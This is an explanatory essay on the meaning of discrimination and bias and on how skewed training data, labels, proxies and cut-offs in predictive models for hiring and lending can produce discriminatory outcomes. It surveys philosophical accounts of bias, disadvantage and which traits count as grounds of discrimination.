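# What discrimination is, and how bias in data becomes discrimination in a model

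## The two meanings of "discriminate", and how a predictive model reaches a decision

In everyday use, discrimination means unfairly favouring one individual or group over another. In the standard cases a person does this, such as an employer who hires a man over an equally qualified woman, or a parole officer who sets stricter conditions for members of a minority. A natural explanation of what is wrong in such cases is that the employer or officer dislikes one group or prefers another.

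Employers, banks and courts now also use predictive models to help them choose between people. A predictive model is a rule that a computer derives from records of past cases. It uses facts about a person to estimate something nobody yet knows about them, such as whether they will repay a loan or do well in a job. Such a model has no likes or dislikes. *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2019) says that an algorithm has "no intrinsic preference for discrimination, and no ulterior motives". If favouring someone requires a preference, a model cannot favour anyone, and the everyday definition seems not to apply to it.

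*Fairness in Machine Learning* (Binns, 2017) discusses several philosophers who hold that discrimination is wrong because of the discriminator's state of mind, such as animosity or contempt. Software has neither, so on their view "algorithmic discrimination" looks like a misnomer. Binns describes two ways they could still use the term. The people who build a model can introduce a bias on purpose or carelessly overlook one. Also, the records behind a model often consist of human judgements, and if prejudice shaped those judgements, a critic can object to the model on that ground. But Binns treats both as special cases and concludes that theories about states of mind do not carry over naturally to models. Either models can do wrong without committing the particular wrong of discrimination, or discrimination never depended on a state of mind. Which of these is right depends partly on what the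 word means and partly on what a model contributes to a decision, which is less than the phrase "the algorithm rejected her" suggests.

### Telling apart and treating unfairly

The word "discrimination" comes from the Latin for "a distinguishing", according to *A survey on measuring indirect discrimination in machine learning* (2015), and to discriminate can still mean simply to tell one thing from another. It can even be a compliment. The legal philosopher John Gardner points out in *Discrimination* that a discriminating person is good at recognizing what makes a better friend or a better film. But most people now use the word to condemn. Sangiuliano observes in *Discrimination*, the current Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, that calling something discriminatory often amounts to alleging wrongdoing. Philosophers disagree about whether the reproach is part of the word's meaning or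 only of how people use it.

*Defining bias in AI-systems* (Lindloff and Siegert, 2025) illustrates the neutral sense with a program that sorts pictures of apples and cucumbers. Each picture is measured on two scales, one from long to round and the other from green to red. On a chart with these two axes, the cucumbers gather in one region and the apples in another, and a very simple neural network can separate them with a straight line. The program then discriminates between apples and cucumbers in a way that no one objects to.

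An employer might sort applications into two piles by the applicant's sex and read only one pile. This is, if anything, simpler than sorting the apples. Lindloff and Siegert say the difference is relevance, because shape and colour matter to whether something is an apple, but sex does not matter to whether someone is qualified for a job. This is a good first answer, but a trait can be statistically relevant, in that it helps predict the outcome, and people may still think it should not count. In the *Introduction* to their textbook on fairness and machine learning, Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan give the example of younger defendants, who are statistically more likely to reoffend. Judges are reluctant to consider this in sentencing because they regard the young as less culpable.

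The two cases also differ because an applicant put in the unread pile loses the chance of a job, while a cucumber loses nothing by being sorted. Gardner marks this difference with a preposition, since to discriminate *against* someone is to discriminate to that person's disadvantage.

Every useful predictive model discriminates in the neutral sense of telling people apart. A hiring model that gave all applicants the same score would not help an employer choose between them. So a complaint against a model has to concern the grounds on which it distinguishes people and what then happens to them, rather than the fact that it distinguishes them.

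### From past cases to a decision

Hiring is a convenient and current example. *Fairness and Bias in Algorithmic Hiring* (Fabris, Baranowska and colleagues, 2023) reports that employers are adopting algorithmic tools at every stage of recruitment. Barocas and colleagues describe a deliberately simple case in which a company wants to choose new staff using each applicant's college grades and interview score.

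The company starts with past cases, the records of people it hired in earlier years. These are not a representative sample of everyone who applied. The company knows how the people it hired turned out, but not how the people it rejected would have done. *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* (Mitchell, Potash and colleagues, 2018) describes the same gap in lending, where a bank never finds out whether an applicant it refused would have repaid.

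The facts that go into the model are its *features*. This model has two. Both are numbers, but one summarises years of coursework and the other records an interviewer's opinion.

Next the company needs a *label*, the recorded outcome that the model is to predict. Roth and Morgenstern (2021), in a chapter on fairness in prediction, stress that the label has to be something one can measure. This requirement often causes problems. The company wants to know whether someone will be a good employee, but its records don't contain that, so it uses a substitute, such as each person's average performance review after two years. Those reviews are managers' opinions, and any unfairness in them becomes part of the label. Even the number of sales closed, which might seem more objective, can be a flawed measure, because customers may respond better to some salespeople than to others for reasons unrelated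 to skill. Courts face the same problem when they want to predict crime but have only records of arrests. Barocas and colleagues explain that an error in the label is particularly damaging because it is certain to pull the predictions away from what the user meant to predict, while an error in a feature may not.

*Training* is the step in which a computer works out the rule. Kleinberg and colleagues note that it involves two algorithms, which people often fail to distinguish. The "trainer" searches the past cases for the rule that best fits the labels. The "screener" is the resulting rule, and it scores new applicants. In the simple example, the trainer is linear regression, a standard statistical method that finds the weights for grades and the interview that bring the predicted reviews as close as possible, overall, to the real ones. The screener is little more than those two weights. The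 weights follow from the past cases, the features and the label, all of which people chose, but nobody at the company chose the weights themselves.

Fitting a model does not separate the patterns a decent employer would want to use from those they would not. Barocas and colleagues compare the link between smoking and cancer with the link between girls and the colour pink. Both are regularities in data, and training picks up one as readily as the other, because the difference between knowledge and stereotype here depends on social norms and moral judgement.

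When someone new applies, the screener combines the applicant's features into a *score*, which here is a predicted review. In other settings the score is a probability. *Classification*, a later chapter of the same textbook, likens the ideal score to a lookup table that gives, for each combination of features, the frequency of the outcome among people with that combination. A score therefore describes people who resemble the applicant in the features recorded. Two applicants with the same grades and interview result get the same score, however much they differ otherwise.

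A score leads to a decision only once someone sets a *cut-off*, the value above or below which a prediction triggers that decision. The company might set it so that the number of applicants above it equals the number of vacancies. More generally, the right cut-off depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. If a bad hire harms the company far more than missing a good one, it has reason to set the cut-off high. A prejudiced manager judges case by case and may be inconsistent, but a skewed rule applies the same weights and cut-off to every applicant. As *A survey on measuring indirect discrimination in machine learning* warns, it may therefore discriminate more systematically and on a larger scale.

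The *decision* comes last, when the company makes an offer or sends a rejection. Scantamburlo, Baumann and Heitz (2023), in *On Prediction-Modelers and Decision-Makers*, object to treating prediction and decision as one thing. A bank that has an estimate of whether a customer will repay still has to consider the interest rate and its business strategy. The people who build the model and the people who decide often work in different departments or companies. From this they draw the strong conclusion that a model by itself cannot cause unfairness. Their example is COMPAS, a tool that scores defendants' risk of reoffending. In their view, its scores create no racial discrimination until a judge acts on them.

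This seems right for decisions about people. The same prediction that a student is likely to drop out could lead one college to turn the student away and another to offer extra teaching, and only the first response harms the student. But this does not free the people who build the model of responsibility. A recruiter who does not know that the past reviews were skewed has no reason to correct for it, and Scantamburlo and colleagues also hold the modeller responsible for telling the decision-maker whatever they need to know to be fair.

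### Where the groups come in

Barocas and colleagues then add two groups to the example, drawn as triangles and squares. The model's features do not include group membership, and the same cut-off applies to everyone, but triangles clear it more often than squares. The immediate reason is that the squares among the past employees had lower performance reviews, and the rule reproduces that difference.

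It can do so without any record of who is a square, because grades differ between the groups. Grades are a *proxy*, a feature that carries information about a trait the model is not given. Proxies are awkward because many are also useful. The age at which someone began to program is evidence of their experience, which matters for a programming job. It also correlates with gender, since boys and girls have not been equally encouraged to start early.

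We can't tell from the records why the squares had lower reviews. Managers may have rated them unfairly, or an unwelcoming workplace may have made them actually perform worse. They may have gone to worse schools, or the groups may differ in some other way. Several of these explanations may be true at once.

The *base rate* of a group is the share of its members for whom the predicted outcome is true. Here, it is the share of squares who would do the job well if the company hired them. The company cannot look this up, because it only has the share of hired squares who received good reviews. If managers rated squares lower than they deserved, the recorded share is lower than the base rate. If the workplace kept squares from doing well, the base rate in that workplace really is lower, although the workplace is at fault. The two situations can look identical in the spreadsheet, but they need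 different remedies.

### A bias, a disparity and a discriminatory decision

Much writing on the subject uses the word "bias" for everything that can go wrong between the past cases and the decision, and Mitchell and colleagues call the word overloaded. It helps to distinguish bias, disparity and discrimination. A bias is a systematic deviation of an estimate from the true value, or a systematic tendency in people's judgement for or against a social group. A disparity is a measured difference between groups in outcomes or errors, and reporting one does not imply that it is unfair. A discriminatory decision disadvantages a person because of a trait they have, and whether it is wrong is a separate question. Understanding discrimination by models requires knowing how a bias produces a disparity, and when a decision that contributes to a disparity is discriminatory.

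Neither step is automatic. *What about fairness, bias and discrimination?*, guidance from Britain's data protection regulator, the ICO, describes a bank that tests a new credit model and finds that women tend to get lower scores than men. This disparity could have more than one source. The bank's records may contain few women, so that the trainer fits the rule mainly to men's repayment patterns. The model can then underrate women even if the women in the records repaid more reliably than the men. Or prejudiced staff may have turned women down in the past, and the model repeats the pattern. The bank's test would show lower scores for women in either case.

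The ICO considers the lower scores enough to make the model appear discriminatory, because the model puts women at a disadvantage, but says using it might still be lawful if the bank can show that it is a proportionate means to a legitimate aim. Kleinberg and colleagues, however, writing about American law, argue that a gap in hiring rates does not by itself establish that anyone has discriminated. Average performance may really differ between the groups, so one has to find out how the gap arose.

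## What bias is: statistical error and departure from a norm

"Bias" can correctly mean either statistical error or departure from a norm. If a bank's credit model gives women lower scores than men, a statistician checking it for bias would compare the scores with how often women in fact repay, while a civil rights lawyer would check whether the bank treats women worse than it should.

The word "bias" comes from lawn bowling. The philosopher Thomas Kelly explains in *Bias: A Philosophical Study* (2022) that ball makers weighted one side of each ball, usually with lead, so that it rolled in a curve, and this built-in pull was the ball's bias. Most modern uses still refer to a pull in one direction, away from the path a thing would otherwise take, but they differ over what that path is.

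### Statistical bias

For a statistician the straight path leads to the true value. Statistical bias is the gap between what an estimate gives on average and the true value of what it estimates:

$$\text{Bias}(\hat\theta) = E[\hat\theta] - \theta$$

Here θ is the true value, θ̂ is the estimate, and E[θ̂] is the expected estimate, which is the average of θ̂ over all the samples the method could have drawn.

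Suppose a company has four employees whose work deserves scores of 2, 4, 6 and 8, so the true average is 5. An analyst estimates the average by picking two employees at random and averaging their scores. The six possible pairs have averages of 3, 4, 5, 5, 6 and 7, which average to 5, so the method has no bias, although four of the six pairs give a wrong answer. Now suppose the weakest employee left before the analyst arrived. The remaining scores are 4, 6 and 8, the possible pairs have averages of 5, 6 and 7, and the expected estimate is 6. As an estimate of the average for the original four employees, it has a bias of 6 − 5 = +1.

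Statistical bias is a property of the method, not of any single result. One of the three remaining pairs gives exactly 5, so a biased method can still give the right answer by luck. A review of Kelly's book in Public Discourse (2023) describes a similar case, in which a pollster interviews a thousand people in one small Californian city that happens to match the whole country perfectly. More data of the same kind doesn't remove the bias, since averaging all three remaining employees gives 6 every time. The bias also depends on the question. If the analyst wanted to know how good the *remaining* staff are, the true value would be 6, and the same method would be unbiased.

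Statisticians sometimes add bias on purpose. Say the analyst can again sample from all four employees, knows that the average at similar firms is 6, and moves each estimate halfway towards 6. The six possible estimates become 4.5, 5, 5.5, 5.5, 6 and 6.5, which average 5.5, so the method now has a bias of +0.5. But the estimates vary much less, and the average squared error falls from about 1.67 to about 0.67. Statisticians call this the bias-variance trade-off. *AI biases as asymmetries* (Waters and Honenberger, 2025) gives the example of lasso regression, which deliberately shrinks a model's weights so that a few unusual cases have less influence on its predictions.

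The formula does not imply wrongdoing. *Bias is a Math Problem, AI Bias is a Technical Problem* (2025), a review of ten years of research, notes that "bias" in its strictest sense carries no sentiment, and that the word came to suggest wrongdoing later, as people began to speak of things like "researcher bias". By 1996 Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum were defining biased computer systems as ones that "systematically and unfairly discriminate" against some people in favour of others. This is close to the everyday definition of discrimination and far from the statistical formula.

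### The bias term and inductive bias

Programmers also use the word in another sense. A simple neural network, like the linear regression in the hiring example, multiplies each feature by a weight, then adds up the results and a constant. The hiring model might be: predicted review = 1 + 0.8 × grade average + 0.5 × interview score. Programmers call the 1 the bias, or bias term. It is the same for every applicant and only moves all the predictions up or down together. In the program that sorts apples from cucumbers, the dividing line would have to pass through the zero point of the chart without a bias term, even if a line elsewhere separated the pictures better. A network can have large bias terms without being statistically biased.

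In *Navigating the muddy waters of bias in artificial intelligence research*, Jarrahi, Karami and colleagues (2026) show how widely the meaning of "bias" varies. They searched for papers with the word in the title, abstract or keywords and narrowed the results to 6,520 about AI. A topic model, which groups texts by words that tend to occur together, found 18 topics in the abstracts, from data problems to social and ethical ones. Some of the researchers treat bias as a statistical parameter to tune, and others as a harm to prevent. Because a search for one word collects every sense of it, this is better evidence of ambiguity than of disagreement. But the ambiguity can mislead a regulator who hears from an engineer that the team has adjusted the model's bias, and who thinks the team has reduced a harm when it has only tuned a parameter.

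*Inductive bias* is the set of assumptions a learning program uses to generalise from cases it has seen to cases it has not. It is nearer to the ordinary meaning of bias, because it inclines the program towards some answers over others. Johnson (2024), in *Varieties of Bias*, credits the idea to the computer scientist Tom Mitchell, who argued in 1980 that a program cannot generalise without such assumptions.

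For example, suppose a company records whether each person has a degree, relevant experience and a referral. These three yes-or-no facts make eight kinds of applicant. Past employees cover five of the kinds, and everyone of the same kind turned out the same way. A rule has to predict success or failure for all eight. The records fix five of the predictions and leave three open, so 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 different rules fit the records perfectly. For any kind of applicant the company has never employed, four of those rules predict success and four predict failure. Jarrahi and colleagues quote Dietterich and Kong, who made the general point in 1995 that without bias, every function remains a possible hypothesis and every future outcome is equally likely.

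To make a prediction, the trainer needs an assumption that is not in the records. It might be that only one of the three facts matters, or that people who share two of the three tend to perform alike. Using linear regression means assuming that each feature adds a fixed amount per unit to the predicted review. Two such assumptions can fit the same past cases equally well and still put different applicants above the cut-off.

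### Bias as whatever settles an open question

Some philosophers think all bias works like this. On the *functional account*, which Louise Antony and Gabbrielle Johnson have developed, a bias is whatever settles a question that the evidence leaves open. Antony (2022), in *The Importance of Being Partial*, takes the problem from the philosopher W. V. O. Quine, who pointed out that infinitely many hypotheses are consistent with any finite set of data. People still learn languages and build scientific theories, so something besides the data, such as our preference for simple hypotheses, must narrow the choice.

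Johnson illustrates this with vision. A circle that is light at the top and dark at the bottom could be a bump lit from above, a hollow lit from below, or ink on flat paper. Most people see a bump, because human vision works as if light came from above. This usually gives the right answer in sunlight. The opposite bias would work better for a deep-sea creature whose light came from cracks in the sea floor.

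A bias of this kind is neutral in itself. Antony compares it to a coin bent to land more often on one face. Stage magicians entertain audiences with such coins, but it is wrong to bet with one against people who think it is fair. Antony says that bad human biases are likewise bad because they operate in the wrong contexts. For example, people tend to assume that the members of a category share some hidden nature. Antony considers this tendency unobjectionable in itself, but holds that it contributes to prejudice when the category is a social group.

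Johnson then describes three evaluators who each reject the same applicant, Mary, for graduate study in mathematics. Mr. T has written books arguing that women are naturally worse at abstract thinking. Ms. O sincerely believes in equality but thinks Mary "just seems less suitable", for reasons she could not defend if questioned. MatGPT is a program trained on data about past admissions and about which admitted students went on to successful careers in mathematics. It scores applicants by their similarity to those students, most of whom were men.

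All three get from the fact that Mary is a woman to the conclusion that she is unsuitable. Mr. T does it through a belief he is willing to defend, and Ms. O through an association she is unaware of. MatGPT can do it without a rule about women, using only a measure of similarity and an unbalanced set of examples. Johnson holds that all three have the same bias because they make the same step from input to output, however they make it. This removes the difficulty about states of mind, at least for bias, since a program can make that step without feeling contempt for anyone.

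It also explains why removing a bias in one place can leave it intact in another. Johnson suggests that argument may work against biases in thought, while biases in perception respond better to repeated exposure to people who do not fit the stereotype. Neither would remove the bias in MatGPT, whose developers would have to change the examples or how the program compares applicants with them.

The functional account gives no way to distinguish Mary's case from the harmless one about shading. Johnson accepts this and says that a neutral account needs a further theory of what makes some biases bad.

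### Bias as departure from a norm

On Kelly's *norm-theoretic account*, bias involves "a systematic departure from a norm or standard of correctness". Public Discourse illustrates this with a criminal court, which ought to convict the guilty and acquit the innocent. Any court will sometimes fail, because witnesses misremember and evidence goes missing. If the failures follow no pattern, the court is fallible but not biased. If they happen because the judge believes that defendants of a certain race are probably guilty, they are systematic, and the court is biased.

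Statistical bias fits this description well. The standard is the true value, and averaging cancels the random errors and leaves the systematic one.

Kelly distinguishes two senses of "biased". We use the *pejorative* sense when we criticise a judge as biased. This sense involves a departure from a genuine norm, one that bears on what people should do or think. When we call a coin biased, we use the *non-pejorative* sense and mean only that it departs from the standard of a fair coin, which lands on each face equally often.

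Even being biased in the pejorative sense does not settle how someone ought to act. Kelly imagines a basketball referee whose family will be murdered unless he fixes a game. If he fixes it, he is biased, but he is also doing what morality and reason require. In the talk *Some Surprising Truths about Bias*, Kelly adds that someone's social environment can make them biased even if their own reasoning is faultless. This resembles MatGPT's situation, since the training may have worked exactly as designed on the examples it had.

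Whether something is biased can also depend on the role it plays. If a woman saw the defendant commit the crime, being convinced of his guilt before the trial would make her a biased judge but not a biased witness. Because people disagree about which norms are genuine, they will also disagree about who is biased. Kelly thinks this is why people accused of bias so often accuse their accusers of bias in return.

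Kelly argues that typical cases of bias are departures from norms of *symmetry*, which require treating like cases alike in whatever respect matters in the context. A college that turns down women and admits equally qualified men breaks such a norm, and so does a referee who calls fouls on only one team. A bent coin also breaks a symmetry, between heads and tails, though nobody is wronged. Not every departure from a norm seems to count as bias, since we would not normally call someone biased for breaking a promise.

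The likeness has to be relevant, as the review of the book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews points out. A judge who convicts where the evidence is overwhelming and acquits where it is weak treats defendants differently without being biased. Someone can also treat people badly without being biased between them. The reviewer recalls a football player's remark that his coach treated everyone the same, "just like dogs".

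Sometimes we have to treat like cases differently. Buridan's ass, a donkey in a philosophical puzzle, stands exactly between two identical bales of hay, has no reason to prefer either, and starves. Kelly concludes that "treat like cases alike" cannot be a norm without exceptions. Johnson suggests that the functional account could apply here, because whatever makes the donkey choose one bale settles a question that the evidence left open.

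### Long division and the even-handed referee

Defining bias as systematic departure from a standard of correctness seems too broad, because it makes a pupil who always makes the same mistake in long division biased. Johnson gives a similar example of someone who always pronounces "Gödel" as "girdle". Kelly discusses long division himself and sees some force in the objection. He replies that he is offering an *explication*, a term he takes from the philosopher Rudolf Carnap. An explication replaces a messy everyday concept with a clearer one that keeps what is theoretically important, and it may depart from ordinary usage in marginal cases.

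The reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews does not think these cases are marginal. People make systematic logical mistakes all the time, and we criticise their arguments as invalid without calling them biased. The reviewer adds an example from basketball, where an attacker who runs into a stationary defender commits a foul called charging, and a defender who moves sideways into an attacker's path commits one called blocking. Kelly had described an incompetent referee who mixes up the two at random and is not biased on Kelly's account. The reviewer's referee always calls charging, whichever team is attacking. His mistakes are systematic, so he is biased on Kelly's account, but he favours neither team and seems merely incompetent.

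Both cases look less damaging to Kelly's account once we specify what the bias is about. The referee shows no bias between the teams, but he favours defenders over attackers, and a team that relies on attacking could reasonably complain. A pupil who always drops the remainder in long division gets answers that are too low on average, which is what a statistician means by bias. Calling the pupil biased sounds wrong because we normally use the word only when somebody gains or loses. This does not fully defend Kelly's account, since consistently saying "girdle" favours nothing and nobody, but it suggests that part of the trouble comes from calling someone biased without saying in what respect.

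In 2025 the journal *Philosophical Studies* published a symposium on Kelly's book. Berker (2025), in *Comments on Kelly*, attacks the distinction between the two senses of "bias". Kelly uses it to defend his account against apparent counterexamples and to answer sceptics about knowledge of the external world. Berker argues that it fails at both tasks, and doubts that the word has a neutral sense. Kelly's reply, *In Defense of Bias* (2025), offers a view of what non-pejorative biases are and denies that every non-evaluative use of the word is a misuse. Statisticians define their term by a formula, so it would remain usable even if Berker were right about ordinary English.

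Johnson's disagreement with Kelly is more fundamental, because it concerns what bias is for. *Varieties of Bias* had already objected that some biases, such as the assumption that light comes from above, do not seem to depart from any genuine norm. Johnson returned to Kelly's account in a symposium paper, *Bias, Norm, and Function* (2025). Kelly's *In Defense of Bias* defends the account and argues in turn that many typical cases of bias are not best understood as involving underdetermination, the gap between evidence and conclusion.

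Suppose the mathematics grades in Mary's application are exceptional and an evaluator ignores them. It seems odd to say that the evaluator's bias filled a gap in the evidence, when the evidence was there and supported her application. A defender of the functional account can answer that even excellent grades never prove that someone will succeed, so there is always a gap to fill. That is true, but it makes bias part of every inference, including fair ones. Kelly's account seems closer to what people mean when they complain about bias, and Johnson's is more useful for finding out how a biased conclusion came about.

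### Symmetry standards for AI systems

In the preprint of their paper, Waters and Honenberger (2024) apply Kelly's idea of symmetry to AI. They begin with a simpler proposal by the philosophers David Danks and Alex John London, that bias is deviation from a standard, and object that it covers far too much. Every crime would be a bias, since it deviates from the standard of legal behaviour, and so would an athlete's performance in a failed tryout. They instead define bias as "violation of a contextually relevant symmetry standard", and allow that many such violations are harmless or even necessary.

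They distinguish three ways an asymmetry can be a problem. The first is *erroneous representation*, in which the model does not match what it is supposed to describe. Their example is a courtroom transcription program that tends to mistranscribe ordinary words as legal terms. The second is *unfair treatment* of people in different groups. The third is *violation of process ideals*, in which a system or its user departs from a good way of reasoning, whatever the result. Nurses who trust a diagnostic machine more than the evidence warrants are biased in this way even when the machine is right.

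Differences between groups can be statistically alike and still call for different responses. Waters and Honenberger see no need to act when a model that predicts prostate cancer gives more false alarms for men than for women, but they call the bias unacceptable when a model that predicts reoffending gives more false alarms for African Americans than for white people. The arithmetic is the same in both cases, so the judgement that one is unfair must rest on something other than the arithmetic.

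Their definition probably narrows the meaning of bias less than they intend. They count a mismatch between a model and the world as a broken symmetry, and also one between a real process and an ideal one. On that reading the failed athlete breaks a symmetry too, between the actual performance and the required one. What counts as bias then depends mostly on the words "contextually relevant", and people still have to decide what those cover. They also advise, more usefully, that anyone who calls a system biased should specify which symmetry standard it violates and whether violating it is undesirable in that context.

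The advice holds whichever account of bias is right. *The Gold in Bias* (2026) treats bias as deviation from a reference standard, and observes that what looks like bias in one setting may be intended in another. *AMBEDKAR* (2025), a paper on language models, measures bias against a reference distribution of "intended, justified, or normatively fair responses". Intended, justified and fair are three different standards. If a model's developers intended it to do something unfair, the model is unbiased by the first standard but biased by the third.

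An engineer might say that MatGPT is unbiased, meaning that its scores correctly predict which applicants will have successful careers in mathematics as things now stand. Mary might call it biased, meaning that it ranks her below men who are no more able than she is. If women still have a harder time in mathematical careers, both could be right, because the engineer is judging the scores against actual careers and Mary is judging them against ability. Until they state their standards, they can't tell whether they disagree about the program.

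## Favouring, disadvantage and traits: the parts of the definition

A bias is a departure from some standard and need not disadvantage anyone, but discrimination against someone does. Sangiuliano begins with the generic definition, on which discriminating against someone means disadvantaging them because of a trait they have. If a manager who dislikes women fires an employee because she is a woman, the disadvantage is losing her job and the trait is being a woman.

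The definition leaves much open, including whether "because of" refers to the manager's reasons or to whatever caused the outcome. This dispute matters most for models that use proxies. The definition's scope depends just as much on what counts as a disadvantage and what counts as a trait.

### Worse off than whom

Treating people differently is discrimination only if it also imposes some disadvantage or harm. Andrew Altman's earlier Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry uses *Brown v. Board of Education*, the 1954 Supreme Court ruling against segregated schools, to explain this. Segregation in American schools kept white children out of black children's schools as well as the other way round, but it discriminated against black children because they were the ones it disadvantaged.

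Gardner identifies a disadvantage by comparing a person with herself. A woman fired for being a woman is worse off than she would have been if she were a man. Comparing her with men who do the same work would not show this disadvantage if all the manager's employees were women, yet firing her for being a woman would still seem discriminatory. When he does employ men, his treatment of them is useful as evidence for the counterfactual comparison. If he has never fired a man, he would probably have kept her if she were one.

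Suppose the hiring formula from earlier, 1 + 0.8 × grade average + 0.5 × interview score, also subtracts 0.5 if the applicant is a woman, and the cut-off is 5. A woman with a grade average of 3 and an interview score of 4 gets 4.9, so the company rejects her. If her form had said "man", she would have got 5.4. This is true even if no men applied. Anyone who has the model's formula can change that entry and calculate again, but nobody can rerun a manager's decision this way. It is harder to know what to change when the formula uses only grades and interviews, because a woman might have had different grades if she had grown up as a boy.

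The philosopher Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen allows for both kinds of comparison. In his definition, which Holroyd (2018) sets out in full, the discriminator must treat the victim worse than he "treats or would treat" someone without the trait. The words "or would treat" make the definition cover the all-female workplace. The discriminator only has to *believe* that the victim has the trait, so a manager who fires a man because he mistakes him for a woman still commits sex discrimination.

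Lippert-Rasmussen, Serritzlew and colleagues (2024), in *What is the folk concept of discrimination?*, tested whether ordinary speakers need a comparison to see discrimination. They gave about 2,000 Danes short stories about hiring at a school and promotion in an organisation. Only some of the stories included a person who did better than the supposed victim. To the researchers' surprise, participants were more inclined to see discrimination when the story had no such person. They were also more inclined to see it when the story mentioned someone from the majority, even someone who had not applied for the job.

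These results count against requiring an actual person who did better. They are weaker evidence against comparison in general, because readers can imagine how the employer would have treated someone else. The study also measured which stories got higher ratings, not whether most people thought any of them described discrimination. Sommer Degn's (2023) dissertation, *Discrimination of the People, by the People, against the People*, which includes this study, reports an average rating of 2.73 on a scale from 1 to 5, slightly on the side of "not discriminatory", for the promotion story in which both the decision-maker and the successful candidate were of the other sex.

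### Disadvantages that turn out well

Suppose the woman the manager fired soon finds a better-paid job. Losing the first job has made her life better overall, but the manager still seems to have discriminated against her. Lippert-Rasmussen therefore distinguishes a *local* disadvantage, a setback in one part of someone's life, from a *global* one, which leaves them worse off overall. The generic definition requires only a local disadvantage. Otherwise, whether the manager discriminated would depend on whether other companies were hiring afterwards.

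Paternalistic discrimination is a harder case, because the discriminator is trying to help. A government might ban women from a dangerous job for their own safety. Hvid, Cecchini and Nielsen, in *'So, the Moral Is: Do Not Take Nude Pictures'*, discuss a teacher who tries to stop girls, but not boys, from sharing intimate pictures of themselves. The teacher wants to protect the girls from an undeserved social backlash.

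One reply is that the girls still suffer a local disadvantage, because they lose some control over their own affairs. Midtgaard and Pedersen (2024), in *Paternalistic Discrimination*, think such treatment is disrespectful for a similar reason, even when it benefits the people it interferes with. They also point out that if girls face a greater risk than boys, a school may have to choose between protecting both equally well and interfering with both equally.

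Wodak (2025), in *Discrimination & Disadvantage*, goes further, using cases from the opioid epidemic to challenge the view that victims of discrimination are always disadvantaged. In the United States, black people are less likely than white people to be prescribed opioid painkillers, and white people are more likely to misuse them, according to a University of Miami summary of research. A doctor who distrusts black patients might, for that reason, refuse one of them a drug to which the patient would have become addicted. The doctor seems to have discriminated against the patient, but has also spared him an addiction.

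If the patient stayed in pain, that is a local disadvantage. If a milder drug worked just as well, a defender of the definition would have to find some other loss, perhaps the patient's loss of a choice. We can nearly always find such a loss if we look hard enough, so requiring a disadvantage rules out very little. Dropping the requirement also has a drawback, because, as Wodak notes, disadvantage is supposed to explain why treating two people differently discriminates against one of them rather than the other. The difficulty of identifying a disadvantage is less pressing for jobs and loans, because applicants usually want them and lose something when they don't get them.

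### Does favouring one person disfavour another?

In the everyday definition, discrimination involves *favouring* one person or group over another. When there is only one job, favouring one applicant means the others don't get it, though this can affect them in different ways.

Suppose Anna, Bea, Carla and David apply for a job. On merit they score 9, 7, 5 and 6, but the employer adds 4 points to David's score because he is a man. David gets it with 10 points.

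- Anna would have got the job without the bonus.
- Bea would not, because Anna was ahead of her. But if Bea had been a man, she would have scored 11 and beaten David.
- Carla would have lost in either case, since even with the bonus she would have had only 9.

On the counterfactual reading, Anna and Bea both lost the job because they are women, although scrapping the bonus would have helped only Anna. Carla had to compete on worse terms, but her complaint is smaller because this made no difference to the result.

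Some benefits, such as high marks, can go to any number of people. If a teacher adds five points to every boy's mark, no girl's mark goes down. The girls are worse off than the boys, but no worse off than if the teacher had added nothing. In *The injustice of discrimination*, Knight calls being worse off than others a comparative disadvantage, and being worse off than you would otherwise have been an absolute one. Knight argues that neither can account for every case of unjust discrimination, and suggests combining them. The generic definition covers the girls if a comparative disadvantage is enough. It also covers them on the counterfactual reading, since each girl would have had five more points as a boy.

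An unlimited benefit can also become limited. If a university later ranks the pupils by their marks, some girls lose a place because of the extra points for boys. Similarly, a bank that lowers its cut-off for one group takes nothing from other applicants as long as it can lend to everyone who qualifies, but once its money runs short, some of them lose loans they would otherwise have received.

Favouring people because of a trait disadvantages others only when someone without the trait could have had the benefit. An employer whose staff are all women might give them a bonus because they are women. We may suspect that he would have been less generous to men, but he has not disadvantaged anyone.

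Nepotism is a problem for the everyday definition. An employer who gives a job to his nephew unfairly favours him over the other applicants and holds a trait against them, namely that they are not related to the employer. Yet, as Sangiuliano notes, nepotism does not seem to be discrimination. A likely reason is that the other applicants have nothing in common except not belonging to this family, which won't count against them at the next company. It would be different if a few families from one ethnic group owned most of the companies in a town, because hiring relatives would then exclude people from work along ethnic lines.

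In *positive discrimination*, an employer or university favours members of a group, often to make up for a disadvantage. This can disadvantage someone else. If a company gives its only vacancy to a woman because she is a woman, when a man would otherwise have got it, he has lost a job because of his sex. Offering extra training to every woman who wants it takes nothing away from men, although they may still complain that nobody offered it to them.

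The people positive discrimination favours may also object to it. Bengtson and Pedersen argue in *Affirmative Action, Paternalism, and Respect* that it is typically paternalistic, and so disrespectful to intended beneficiaries who oppose it. But they think not helping those beneficiaries can also be disrespectful.

*Laypeople's Attitudes Towards Fair, Affirmative, and Discriminatory Decision-Making Algorithms* (2025) found that people disagree about algorithms that favour marginalised groups. Some participants from the dominant racial group rated these algorithms as negatively as discriminatory ones. People probably disagree partly because they differ on which groups, if any, have been marginalised in the past. Two people can therefore agree that unfair favouring is wrong but disagree about whether a particular algorithm does it.

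### Which traits count

On the *unrestricted view*, any trait can be a ground of discrimination, so a restaurant owner who refuses to serve Scorpios discriminates against them. Philosophers have tested this view with odd examples, such as people born in pink hospitals. It has some appeal, since a Scorpio who is turned away has done as little to give the owner a reason as someone he turns away for their race.

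But nepotism also seems to count as discrimination on this view. Another supposed counterexample is an employer who chooses between applicants by tossing a coin, though one could reply that how a coin lands is not a trait of an applicant. For predictive models, the main difficulty with the view is that it covers too much. A hiring model that rejects people for low grades disadvantages them because of a trait, so it counts as discriminating, and the word "discrimination" no longer helps us pick out the cases that worry people.

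Restricting the definition to *immutable* traits, which people did not choose and can't change, would cover race and age but leave out religion and marital status, even though an employer can surely discriminate against Catholics or single mothers. The restriction would also fail to exclude nepotism, since people do not choose their relatives.

Lippert-Rasmussen proposes that the trait must be *socially salient*, meaning that it shapes how people treat each other in many areas of life, such as work, shopping and dealings with the police. Race, sex and religion are socially salient. Altman's entry contrasts them with musical and culinary tastes, and a later version uses toenail length. In *Wrongful Discrimination* (2025), Lippert-Rasmussen uses "group discrimination" to mean treating people differently because they belong to different socially salient groups.

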